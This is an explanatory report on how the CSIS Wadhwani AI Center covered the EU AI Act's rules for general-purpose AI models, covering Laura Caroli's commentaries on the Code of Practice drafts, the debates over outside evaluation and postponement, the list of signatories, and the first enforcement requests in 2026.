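# The CSIS Wadhwani AI Center on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

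## The think tank, its authors and the EU rules they wrote about

The European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. Most of the law deals with AI systems used for particular purposes, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and sorts them by the risk they pose. A shorter part deals with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act states developers' duties in broad terms, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in detail how they can meet them. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, called the Code key to the Act's implementation and noted the heated discussions around it.

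The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, was one of the American institutions that followed those discussions. Its Wadhwani AI Center published commentaries, interviews and podcast episodes on the Code from the first draft onwards. Laura Caroli wrote the commentaries, one on each of the first two drafts. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, from early 2025, she complained that many people outside Europe had stopped paying attention to the Act because they thought it was settled, while the real dispute was over the Code.

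### The center and its authors

CSIS opened the center in April 2023 with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee who founded and led software and AI companies (Wadhwani Foundation, *CSIS Launches Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies*, 2023). Its staff advise US officials and testify before Congress. Much of their work concerns chip export controls and military AI, and European regulation is a small part of it. CSIS accepts corporate donations. It takes no institutional positions on policy, so the arguments in a CSIS commentary are its author's own.

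According to Caroli's profile at Tech Policy Press, *Laura Caroli*, she worked for ten years for Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, on AI, digital policy, consumer protection and defense, and co-led the negotiations on the AI Act at technical level. Benifei was one of the two rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through the Parliament. When Caroli writes that a proposed measure exceeds what the Act's negotiators intended, she is therefore writing partly from first-hand knowledge. She also had a stake in the law's success. In her July 2025 article *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, published outside CSIS, she urged the Commission to resist calls for delay.

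Gregory C. Allen had no such tie to the Act. He worked on AI strategy at the US Department of Defense before joining CSIS, where he directed the center and was the founding host of its podcast. Aalok Mehta succeeded him as director in November 2025. Mehta had been Responsible AI Policy Lead at Google and had overseen domestic policy at OpenAI (CSIS, 2025). Both companies develop models that fall under the EU rules, so his past jobs are relevant to anything the center publishes on those rules under him. Caroli's work on the Code came before Mehta's appointment.

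The two main voices, Allen and Caroli, have both left CSIS. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser until April 2026, when he announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. CSIS now lists Caroli as a former senior fellow.

### What they published

Before the center was founded, Allen's first contribution was a 2022 interview with Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian member of the European Parliament who was the Act's other rapporteur. The titles on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page from the center's first months, late May to early July 2023, cover semiconductor supply chains, the G7, existential risk and Senator Chuck Schumer's plans for US legislation, but not the EU's rules for GPAI models.

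Regular coverage began in 2024 with CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*. The dates for that year's episodes come from MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The AI Policy Podcast*, and the dates for later episodes come from the podcast's feed.

| Date | Author or host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Allen | Interview with Tudorache on the European approach to AI regulation |
| 8 February 2024 | Allen | Podcast segment on the Act's progress towards adoption |
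| 29 March 2024 | Allen | Podcast segment on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and how it fits with the Act |
| 23 August 2024 | Allen | Podcast segment on the Act's entry into force |
| 16 September 2024 | Allen | Podcast interview with Tudorache, including the future of the AI Office |
| November 2024 | Caroli | Commentary for CSIS on the first draft of the Code |
| 25 November 2024 | Allen | Podcast segment on the same draft |
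| Early 2025 | Caroli | Commentary for CSIS on the second draft |
| 10 April 2025 | Allen | Podcast segment on the AI Continent Action Plan, the EU's plan to build up its own AI industry |
| 22 April 2025 | Caroli | Questions and answers on the Action Plan |
| 7 August 2025 | Allen | Podcast segment on why some companies declined to sign the Code |
| 28 August 2025 | Caroli | Interview with Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office |
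| 5 September 2025 | Allen | Podcast interview with Marietje Schaake, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code |
| 21 November 2025 | Allen | Podcast segment on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law |
| 6 March 2026 | Allen | Podcast interview with Owen Larter of Google DeepMind on AI standards, including their role in the Act |

Many of the podcast items are short. The segment on the first draft fills the last seven minutes of a half-hour episode, and the one on the Action Plan lasts about three minutes. The discussion of companies that refused to sign lasts about twenty minutes, and the conversation with Schaake lasts fifty. Caroli's two commentaries are the only sustained written argument about the Code.

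The guests were mostly people involved in making or enforcing the rules. Tudorache steered the Act through the Parliament, Sioli runs the office that enforces its GPAI rules, and Schaake helped write the Code. Larter, who speaks for a company that must comply, appeared only in March 2026, in an episode about standards.

The center's written work on this subject stops after September 2025. An October 2025 piece by Caroli, for which CSIS lists Matt Mande as co-author, is about the United Nations. By the end of October 2026 the center had moved on to other subjects, and the titles CSIS displayed were about Russian drones, data centers, US-China summits and AI agents that escaped containment. The Commission had held its enforcement powers over GPAI models for almost three months by then.

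### What the Act demands of model developers

Under the Act, a company that develops a GPAI model and places it on the EU market is a provider. Article 53 requires every provider to write technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, and to give a smaller set of information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Two annexes to the Act list what both must contain. Caroli's commentary on the second draft explains that the AI Office needs the documentation to check compliance, test models and request measures when something goes wrong, while a downstream provider needs enough information to integrate a model it did not build.

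Article 53 also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content, following a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they release the model under a free license and publish its parameters, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to the most powerful models.

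Those models fall under Article 55 as well. The Act calls them GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and that could spread widely, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. Their providers have four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
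- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act uses computing power to decide which models belong in this tier. It presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs on numbers. The figure is a total for the whole of training and has nothing to do with how fast the hardware ran. Engineers often estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 400 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens would come to

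6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25,

or more than three times the threshold. Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the Act allows for that in both directions. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the tier despite its size, and the Commission can place a smaller model there on the strength of its capabilities or reach.

### Why the EU used a code

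The AI Act is a product safety law, and EU product safety law normally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Caroli describes the process in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Commission gives the European standards bodies a mandate, and experts there, mostly from industry, turn the legal requirements into operational rules. The Commission then checks the result against the mandate. Once it adopts a standard, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law.

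The legislators took a different approach to GPAI models, and Caroli gives several reasons. Safety work on the most powerful models was new, and even basic practices such as a risk management system were not yet common. When she wrote in November 2024, only a handful of models had crossed the compute threshold, and few companies knew how to manage them. Above all, the GPAI rules were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and standards take much longer to develop.

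She was right about the timing. She reported that the standards bodies were aiming to finish their work on high-risk AI systems, the Act's main subject, by April 2025. They missed that date, and in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Researchers at interface, a think tank in Berlin, give another reason for using a code. Specific rules for a fast-moving technology will go out of date before they apply, while vague rules leave companies unsure how to comply. A code is easier to revise than a statute and can be more detailed.

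Article 56 therefore required the AI Office to have a code of practice drawn up with the providers, downstream companies, independent experts and civil society groups. Caroli calls this co-regulation, in which a public authority and the companies it regulates work out the details of a law together with other interested parties. She writes that it resembles standard-setting but lacks a formal mandate and an established standards body to run it. The drafters also had to take international approaches into account. Before the Act was final, CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) had advised the G7 countries to develop their own voluntary code quickly enough to influence the European one.

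The Code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard because only a standard gives a company the formal presumption that it complies. Caroli nevertheless expected the Code to have a similar effect in practice if the Commission approved it for general use across the EU. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act and may face closer scrutiny from regulators, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned clients in *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is also meant to be temporary. Caroli expected it to govern GPAI models only until standards were ready, and *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), from the Brussels think tank EPC, likewise treats it as help for companies while the standards are being written.

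The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it in the days before the GPAI rules began to apply, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists the Code's three chapters as Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two correspond to Article 53 and concern every provider. The third corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. It requires a company to write a Safety and Security Framework, which is its policy for assessing and reducing those risks.

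### When the rules apply and what a breach can cost

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, the date the European Commission had announced with the second draft. For the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone under them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

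Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the rules apply regardless of a company's nationality, so they cover the large American and Chinese providers if they make their models available in the EU. Article 101 of the Act limits fines for GPAI providers to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

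## How far industry should shape the Code of Practice

The Act allowed the AI Office to invite model developers to help draw up the Code but did not specify how much influence they should have. The text was written by thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office had chosen for their expertise and lack of financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on models with systemic risk. In November 2024, Caroli thought the experts had struck a reasonable balance, but in early 2025 she warned that the exercise would be pointless if they lost the companies' support.

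### Who took part

Around 1,000 people took part in the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to Caroli's first commentary for CSIS. More than two-thirds were individual experts and academics, 21 percent were from industry, and 4 percent, or about 40 people, represented model providers, the companies the Code was for. The AI Office had intended to work behind closed doors but changed its mind under public and political pressure.

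Participant numbers are a poor guide to influence, because providers also had a workshop group of their own, where they could tell the AI Office which measures they thought feasible. Caroli expected the "true, unfiltered interactions" to happen there and the working groups to matter less. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the providers had a workshop on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out. Other participants depended on working-group meetings and written comments. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the drafters received 354 responses.

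Caroli did not object to the providers' special access. She thought the drafters would probably take their feedback "very seriously" because providers would have to put the rules into practice. She described the first draft as balanced between managing risk and leaving room for innovation, chiefly because its requirements depended on the risk of the model and the size of the company. She correctly predicted that civil society groups would ask for stricter measures, and that providers would call the existing ones unfeasible and a threat to trade secrets.

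### A second draft both softer and stricter

The second draft, twice as long as the first, appeared in December 2024. Caroli responded in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*. She mentions the turbulent start of the Trump administration, so she must have written it after Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and before the third draft came out on 11 March.

She divides the participants into factions. In civil society, effective altruists and "long-termists" worried about existential risk and wanted strong safety measures for the most advanced models. Consumer and human rights organizations cared more about privacy and fundamental rights in the near term. Rightsholders wanted companies to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data so they could enforce their rights. Industry made up about a fifth of the participants. It consisted of providers of models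 with systemic risk, other providers, downstream companies (mostly small and medium-sized) and open-source developers, who overlapped with the rest. The civil society groups pushed for stricter and more detailed obligations, and industry answered that these were unfeasible or went beyond the Act.

Caroli thought the drafters gave something to each side. Most measures in the first draft began with "signatories will". Those in the second used "signatories commit to", which she took as a way of stressing that the Code was voluntary. The change turned out to mean little, since the measures in the third draft use "shall" and those in the final Code use "will" again. A new clause in the second draft made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The biggest concession was that companies would now need outside evaluators only in what she calls residual cases.

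Other changes added to companies' obligations. Companies would have to review their Safety and Security Frameworks every six months. The first draft had required a yearly review, and the Act sets no interval. For the most severe risks, they would have to put roughly as much effort into elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, as into their leading research projects outside safety. Caroli defended that demand by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that safety and capabilities often have to advance together. She was less happy with a passage on sharing evaluation tools with other organizations, which would have companies consider hiring extra staff so that their safety researchers' workload did not grow. She called it "laudable but very intrusive" and, at best, feasible only for large companies.

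The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also attached numerical targets to many measures. Under one, larger providers would have spent 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The drafters dropped all such targets from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in several cases because companies could have gamed them.

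The transparency section added the most detail on training data. Caroli concedes that most of the additions only elaborated on the Act's own list. But companies would also have to tell the authorities how they had acquired the rights to their data, which organizations managed the people who created or annotated it, and how they dealt with child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, copyrighted works and personal data. She thinks the omission of violent imagery and terrorist content reflects the particular sensitivities of the drafters and the groups around them.

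### Caroli's case for industry's consent

Caroli closes by warning that companies could reject the Code, because the Act lets them demonstrate compliance by other means and because civil society and independent experts far outnumbered industry in the drafting. If the Code went "against" industry, she argues, it "will have no legitimacy and will remain a void and purposeless exercise". The AI Office could then write the rules itself, as the Act allows if no code is ready by 2 August 2025, but Caroli thinks that such a failure would damage the credibility of the Act and of the EU. The danger was greater in early 2025 because large technology companies were siding with a new US president against Europe. She therefore wants the drafters to seek consensus, as standards bodies do, with industry as "a responsible protagonist and not a reluctant rule-taker".

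She did not want Europe to give up its rules, and she told providers to engage constructively and take responsibility for their power.

The argument treats the Code's adoption and its legitimacy as one question. Companies must consent to a voluntary code for it to be used, but its legitimacy could just as well depend on the people the models affect. The argument is also hard to reconcile with her first commentary, because if the decisive conversations took place in the provider workshops, industry's small share of the plenary was no great handicap. The drafters had some leverage too, because the AI Office could write its own rules, and a company that blocked the Code risked getting something it liked less.

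### Complaints from both sides

The third draft satisfied neither camp. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objected in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, that many measures had no legal basis in the Act. Its examples included duties that apply while a model is still in development, although many models never reach the market; detailed instructions for setting up evaluation teams; and mandatory outside assessments, which it said legislators had explicitly rejected when they negotiated the Act. CCIA argued that a Code that demanded more than the law would defeat its own purpose by leaving signatories worse off than companies that refused to sign.

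The law is less clear on outside assessments than CCIA suggests. The Act does not explicitly require them, and Article 55 does not mention them. But Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to independent external testing "as appropriate", and the drafters relied on it.

Civil society groups saw the same draft as a retreat. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the working groups, complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and threats to democracy, had become optional. It also found the transparency and copyright duties weaker, and wanted "signatories commit to" to replace every "signatories are encouraged". Caroli had counted "commit to" among the concessions to industry. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, which Küsters wrote for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argued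 that the draft largely codified what big American companies were already doing. He thought restricting external audits favored those companies because they can more easily do audits internally.

CCIA judged the Code against the Act, which it insisted was the only relevant benchmark, while CAIDP and Küsters compared it with earlier drafts and objected to what the drafters had taken out. Both complaints could be true, because a draft can require less than the one before it and still require more than the Act.

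By June 2025 the dispute had shifted to access, with Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accusing the Commission of meeting bilaterally with a few leading US companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had just retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society. Reversing Caroli's argument, they argued that the Code owed its legitimacy to its 1,000 participants, and that the Commission put this legitimacy at risk by treating big companies' signatures as the measure of success. A company could then threaten not to sign until the text suited it. Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before there was a final text, and they took this as evidence that signatures had little to do with content. They added that the Commission could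 adopt the Code without those signatures, and that companies would still have to comply with the Act.

A group of members of the European Parliament, including Caroli's former employer Brando Benifei, made a similar complaint after the final text came out. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed public transparency provisions and weakened those on risk. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, but that nobody had consulted the Parliament on such significant changes.

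Successive texts of the Code partly support this. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), companies were to publish their frameworks and their reports on individual models, with redactions where necessary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they list possible risks, but these rights are not among the four risks that the chapter requires every signatory to treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Caroli called the Code weakened in her July 2025 article.

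### Outside evaluation and framework reviews, draft by draft

Caroli gave outside evaluation as her main example of the second draft going easier on industry, and the interval between framework reviews as one example of it getting stricter. Both provisions changed again after she wrote.

| Version | Outside evaluation before release | Review of the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Signatories will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | "an annual assessment" |
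| Second draft, December 2024 | "limited to a subset of the systemic risks": those for which the company cannot show that its model adds no risk to models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to test | "every six months", or sooner when a new model enters the top tier |
| Third draft, March 2025 | From 2 November 2025, "for all systemic risks identified", unless the model derives from a safe one or is similarly safe | "every 12 months", or sooner after a material change |
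| Final text, July 2025 | "Signatories will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", unless the model is similarly safe or the company cannot find an evaluator | "every 12 months", or sooner if the company has grounds to doubt its framework |

Providers had told the drafters that the market for evaluators was too immature and that a strict rule could become a system of advance approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release, and Caroli notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with them. The second draft was a compromise. Caroli's word "residual" fits a minor variation on an existing model. But a company whose model had novel capabilities would have had to show that the model added no risk, so the most advanced developers might well still have needed outside evaluators.

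The third draft made outside evaluation the rule again and gave companies until November 2025 to find evaluators. The final text has no grace period. It exempts a model that is as safe as one already on the market, but only if it scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not raise the risk. A new flagship model will rarely qualify. The exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator is easier to abuse. A company that starts looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still appoints nobody may skip outside evaluation. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify itself to the AI Office.

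Providers therefore lost their fight against the requirement, though Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that there had been talk of removing it. Küsters's complaint about restricted audits holds if the comparison is with the first draft, which listed no exemptions, but the third draft asked for more outside evaluation than the second. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) nevertheless lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. That counts against Caroli's fear that companies would abandon a code containing measures they disliked, although these companies had won concessions elsewhere.

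The review interval for companies' frameworks was one of those concessions. In notes to the third draft, the drafters explained that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" had complained about paperwork that did little for safety, so they lengthened the interval from six months back to 12. Küsters objected that companies would now reassess risks only ad hoc. That was true of Model Reports, the documents on individual models that companies send to the AI Office, but frameworks still had a yearly review. The final Code restored a fixed interval for the reports too. Companies must update those on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, is about as safe as an earlier one or will have a more capable successor within a month.

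### What became of Caroli's recommendations

Caroli had also made five requests to the drafters, and the final Code meets two of them. One concerned measure 10.5 of the second draft, which applied to companies that only license or release a model and do not build it into any system themselves. They would have had to use their license terms to make customers evaluate the model to the same standard of rigor, with some allowance for the customers' resources. Caroli objected that this amounted to a new obligation for downstream providers, because the Act gives them a role only in sharing information. The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues instead requires the signatory to test its model under the conditions in which it expects others to use it. The chapter also partly addresses CCIA's complaint that providers cannot see what happens downstream, since a company has to consider how others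 use similar models only if it knows about those uses.

She also asked for clearer documentation because the second draft contained duplications. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out three measures, and a single Model Documentation Form, introduced in the third draft, collects the required information. In their notes, the drafters credit stakeholders in general, so it is impossible to say what Caroli's commentary contributed to either change.

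Her proposal to turn the outline of the Safety and Security Framework into a checklist came half true. The final chapter lists what a framework must contain, including:

- the points during development at which the company will run extra tests;
- the levels of risk it distinguishes, and the safeguards it needs at each;
- its estimate of when its models will reach the next level;
- who in the company is responsible for what.

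Caroli wanted all the key operational steps in one list, as in existing risk management standards, but the final Code still spreads them over the rest of the chapter.

She had less success with deadlines. The Act does not explicitly provide for internal timelines, so she wanted the drafters to streamline them and make clear that they were meant to help companies and could not trigger fines. The final chapter still states many deadlines as commitments. A company has five business days to give the AI Office access to a newly confirmed framework. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. But a company acting in good faith may deliver a Model Report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version at once.

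The remaining request concerned the public summary of training content. Under the Act, the Code was supposed to cover how detailed that summary should be, but Caroli noticed that the second draft didn't address this. She wanted the participants to settle the question because it mattered so much to both rightsholders and industry. Instead, the Commission's AI Office worked on a template "in parallel and independently from the Code", according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The Commission planned to discuss the template with the member states and the Parliament before adopting it, and published it in July 2025. Companies that feared for their trade secrets and rightsholders who wanted to know what was in the training data had to make their case to the Commission, but didn't have to reach an agreement with each other.

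## Whether to sign the Code and whether to postpone the rules

By the summer of 2025 the drafters had almost finished the Code. Companies had to decide whether to sign it, and the EU had to decide whether the rules should start on time. On 10 July, hours before the Commission released the final text, Caroli and Risto Uuk published an article in Tech Policy Press warning companies against refusing to sign and the Commission against postponing the rules. Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and took part in the drafting.

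### The case for keeping to the date

Their main argument is that the duties that took effect on 2 August come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and the Code only helps companies meet them. Companies had known the date since mid-2024, and a company that disliked the Code could work with the Commission on another way to comply.

Caroli and Uuk also thought the burden was lighter than the complaints suggested. Only a handful of providers faced the strictest rules. Many already followed the Frontier Safety Commitments, voluntary promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, acknowledged in Paris that the Code largely matched industry's best practices. But the Code was then only in its second draft, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.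 Caroli and Uuk conceded that the companies' frameworks helped less with transparency and copyright, but they thought any provider could manage those duties and that what seemed to be missing was "the willingness to do it."

They argued that further delay would undermine legal certainty, deter investment and penalize companies that had prepared early. They also cited surveys in which large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to go ahead as planned.

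They argued that signing would help a company keep regulators' trust. The AI Office would regard signatories as acting in good faith and give them time to put the Code into practice. Other companies would have to explain their own methods, in a dialogue that could turn into an investigation. Even threatening not to sign would hurt a company, because it "erodes trust with regulators".

Caroli had warned earlier in the year that a Code "against" industry would be void and purposeless. She and Uuk later wrote that industry's messaging had moved into "the realm of propaganda". They singled out Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, who signed a letter asking for a pause three months after saying publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem.

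Most of this change probably reflects different circumstances. When Caroli wrote her earlier commentary, the drafters could still win companies over by changing the text. By July they had made their concessions, and companies were asking the EU to postpone a date in the law. But Caroli's reasoning changed too. She had described rejection by industry as a threat to the credibility of the Act and of the EU, whereas the July article treats a refusal mainly as a problem for the company that refuses. If the article is right, the drafters needed industry's consent less than she had thought. Some of the article's harder line may come from Uuk.

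### The case for waiting or refusing

Caroli and Uuk were answering two letters. On 30 June, 33 European startup founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and "still being debated", and warned that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 3 July, 46 chief executives of leading European technology companies, who called themselves "AI Champions", asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the GPAI rules. American companies were also concerned about the timeline, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU’s Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*.

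The founders had a better case than Caroli and Uuk allow. A company could know in 2024 that it would have to publish a summary of its training content, but not how much detail the Commission would accept, because it did not publish the template until July 2025. The Act's timetable left three months between the Code and the start of the rules, but companies had 23 days to read the final text, decide whether to sign and, if they had a model ready for release, comply. Small developers with few lawyers had the most reason to complain.

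However, few startups train models with systemic risk, so most of the founders faced only the lighter duties, if any, and nobody could be fined for the first year. The request also came too late. Only the Parliament and the member states could change a date in the Act, and when they did so for the high-risk rules, eight months passed between the Commission's proposal and publication.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Extra time would not have resolved these objections. A signatory takes on detailed commitments that the regulator can check, some of which, according to CCIA, have no basis in the law, and it gets no formal presumption of compliance in return. A company that is confident it meets Articles 53 and 55 might reasonably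 prefer to show that directly.

But refusing to sign also creates uncertainty, because a non-signatory cannot be sure in advance what evidence the AI Office will accept. Not every critic of the timetable rejected the Code. Mensch had asked for a pause, but his company, Mistral, had signed by late August.

### What the AI Office offered signatories

Caroli asked the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, about non-signatories in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025). More than 25 companies had signed by then. Sioli compared the Code to a checklist that made her officials' work easier. She said that if a company used its own methods, officials would have to ask more questions to understand those methods, though there was "no reason to be unfriendly".

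Caroli also asked whether signatories would get more trust and more freedom to implement the measures internally. Sioli answered that trust went "in both directions" but did not promise extra freedom. Caroli asked her questions more to clear up confusion than to challenge, and she did not bring up Meta's objections.

The Commission had made a more definite offer in July, saying it would focus enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the Code (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

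Allen returned to the subject a week after Caroli's interview, in The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake* (2025). Schaake had chaired the working group on providers' internal risk management and governance. The episode covers the drafting and the systemic risks the Act addresses. It also spends about three and a half minutes on how the Code helps companies demonstrate compliance.

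### An example with two models

Suppose an American company releases a model in October 2025 that took 4 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, four times the threshold for systemic risk. The company still sells a model from 2024 that took 8 × 10^24, or 80 percent of the threshold.

The new model falls under Articles 53 and 55 from the day of its release. The company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and appoint a representative in the EU before the release. The older model falls only under Article 53, and the company has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. Sioli explained this extra time in the interview, and Caroli said the point had caused "a lot of confusion".

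| Date | If the company signed the whole Code | If it did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | For the new model, it fills in the Code's Model Documentation Form and gives the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report | It owes the same duties under the Act but chooses its own methods |
| Until 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gives it time to put the Code into practice | The AI Office may ask how it complies |
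| From 2 August 2026 | The Commission checks mainly whether it follows the Code | The Commission can demand the information it needs to judge the company's methods |
| By 2 August 2027 | For the 2024 model, it needs documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, and can use the Code for the first two | It needs the same three things and must show in its own way that they are adequate |

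Signing the Code doesn't change any of the Act's dates. A signatory accepts the Code's deadlines and paperwork and in return knows what the AI Office expects. A non-signatory can design a leaner process, but the AI Office may find it inadequate after the model is on sale.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, without explaining the drop. The best-known 2025 signatories were still listed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

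Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reported that a task force of the Code's signatories, which the AI Office chairs, first met in January 2026 and would coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research.

Companies that don't sign the Code may have less freedom than Sioli's answer suggested. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes from the requests that the AI Office expected a provider either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". On that reading, the AI Office judges every provider against the Code. This supports Caroli's expectation that the Code would have much the same effect as a standard, as well as the complaint that it is voluntary in name only.

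### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The campaign for delay had more success with the high-risk rules. Sioli told Caroli in August 2025 that the Commission was checking whether the technical standards for those rules would be ready. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that in September the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay. Two months later, the Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus on AI.

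The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the changes. The regulation postponed the rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to August 2028.

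The regulation left the GPAI rules unchanged, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states that it neither suspends nor defers them. The regulation also gives the AI Office more responsibilities. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that when one company or group develops both a GPAI model and an AI system built on it, only the AI Office now supervises that system. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is a typical case. The other changes include two new prohibitions and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

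The 46 chief executives therefore got the pause they wanted for the rules that still lacked standards, but not for the GPAI rules, which already had a Code. If the EU had also paused the GPAI rules for two years, they would have started in August 2027, and the Commission could not have used them against model developers in 2026.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

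- how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. Only 21 companies had signed the Copyright chapter by September, so at least ten of the recipients must not have signed it. But the Commission selected companies for missing disclosures, and a signatory that failed to publish its summary could have received the same letter.

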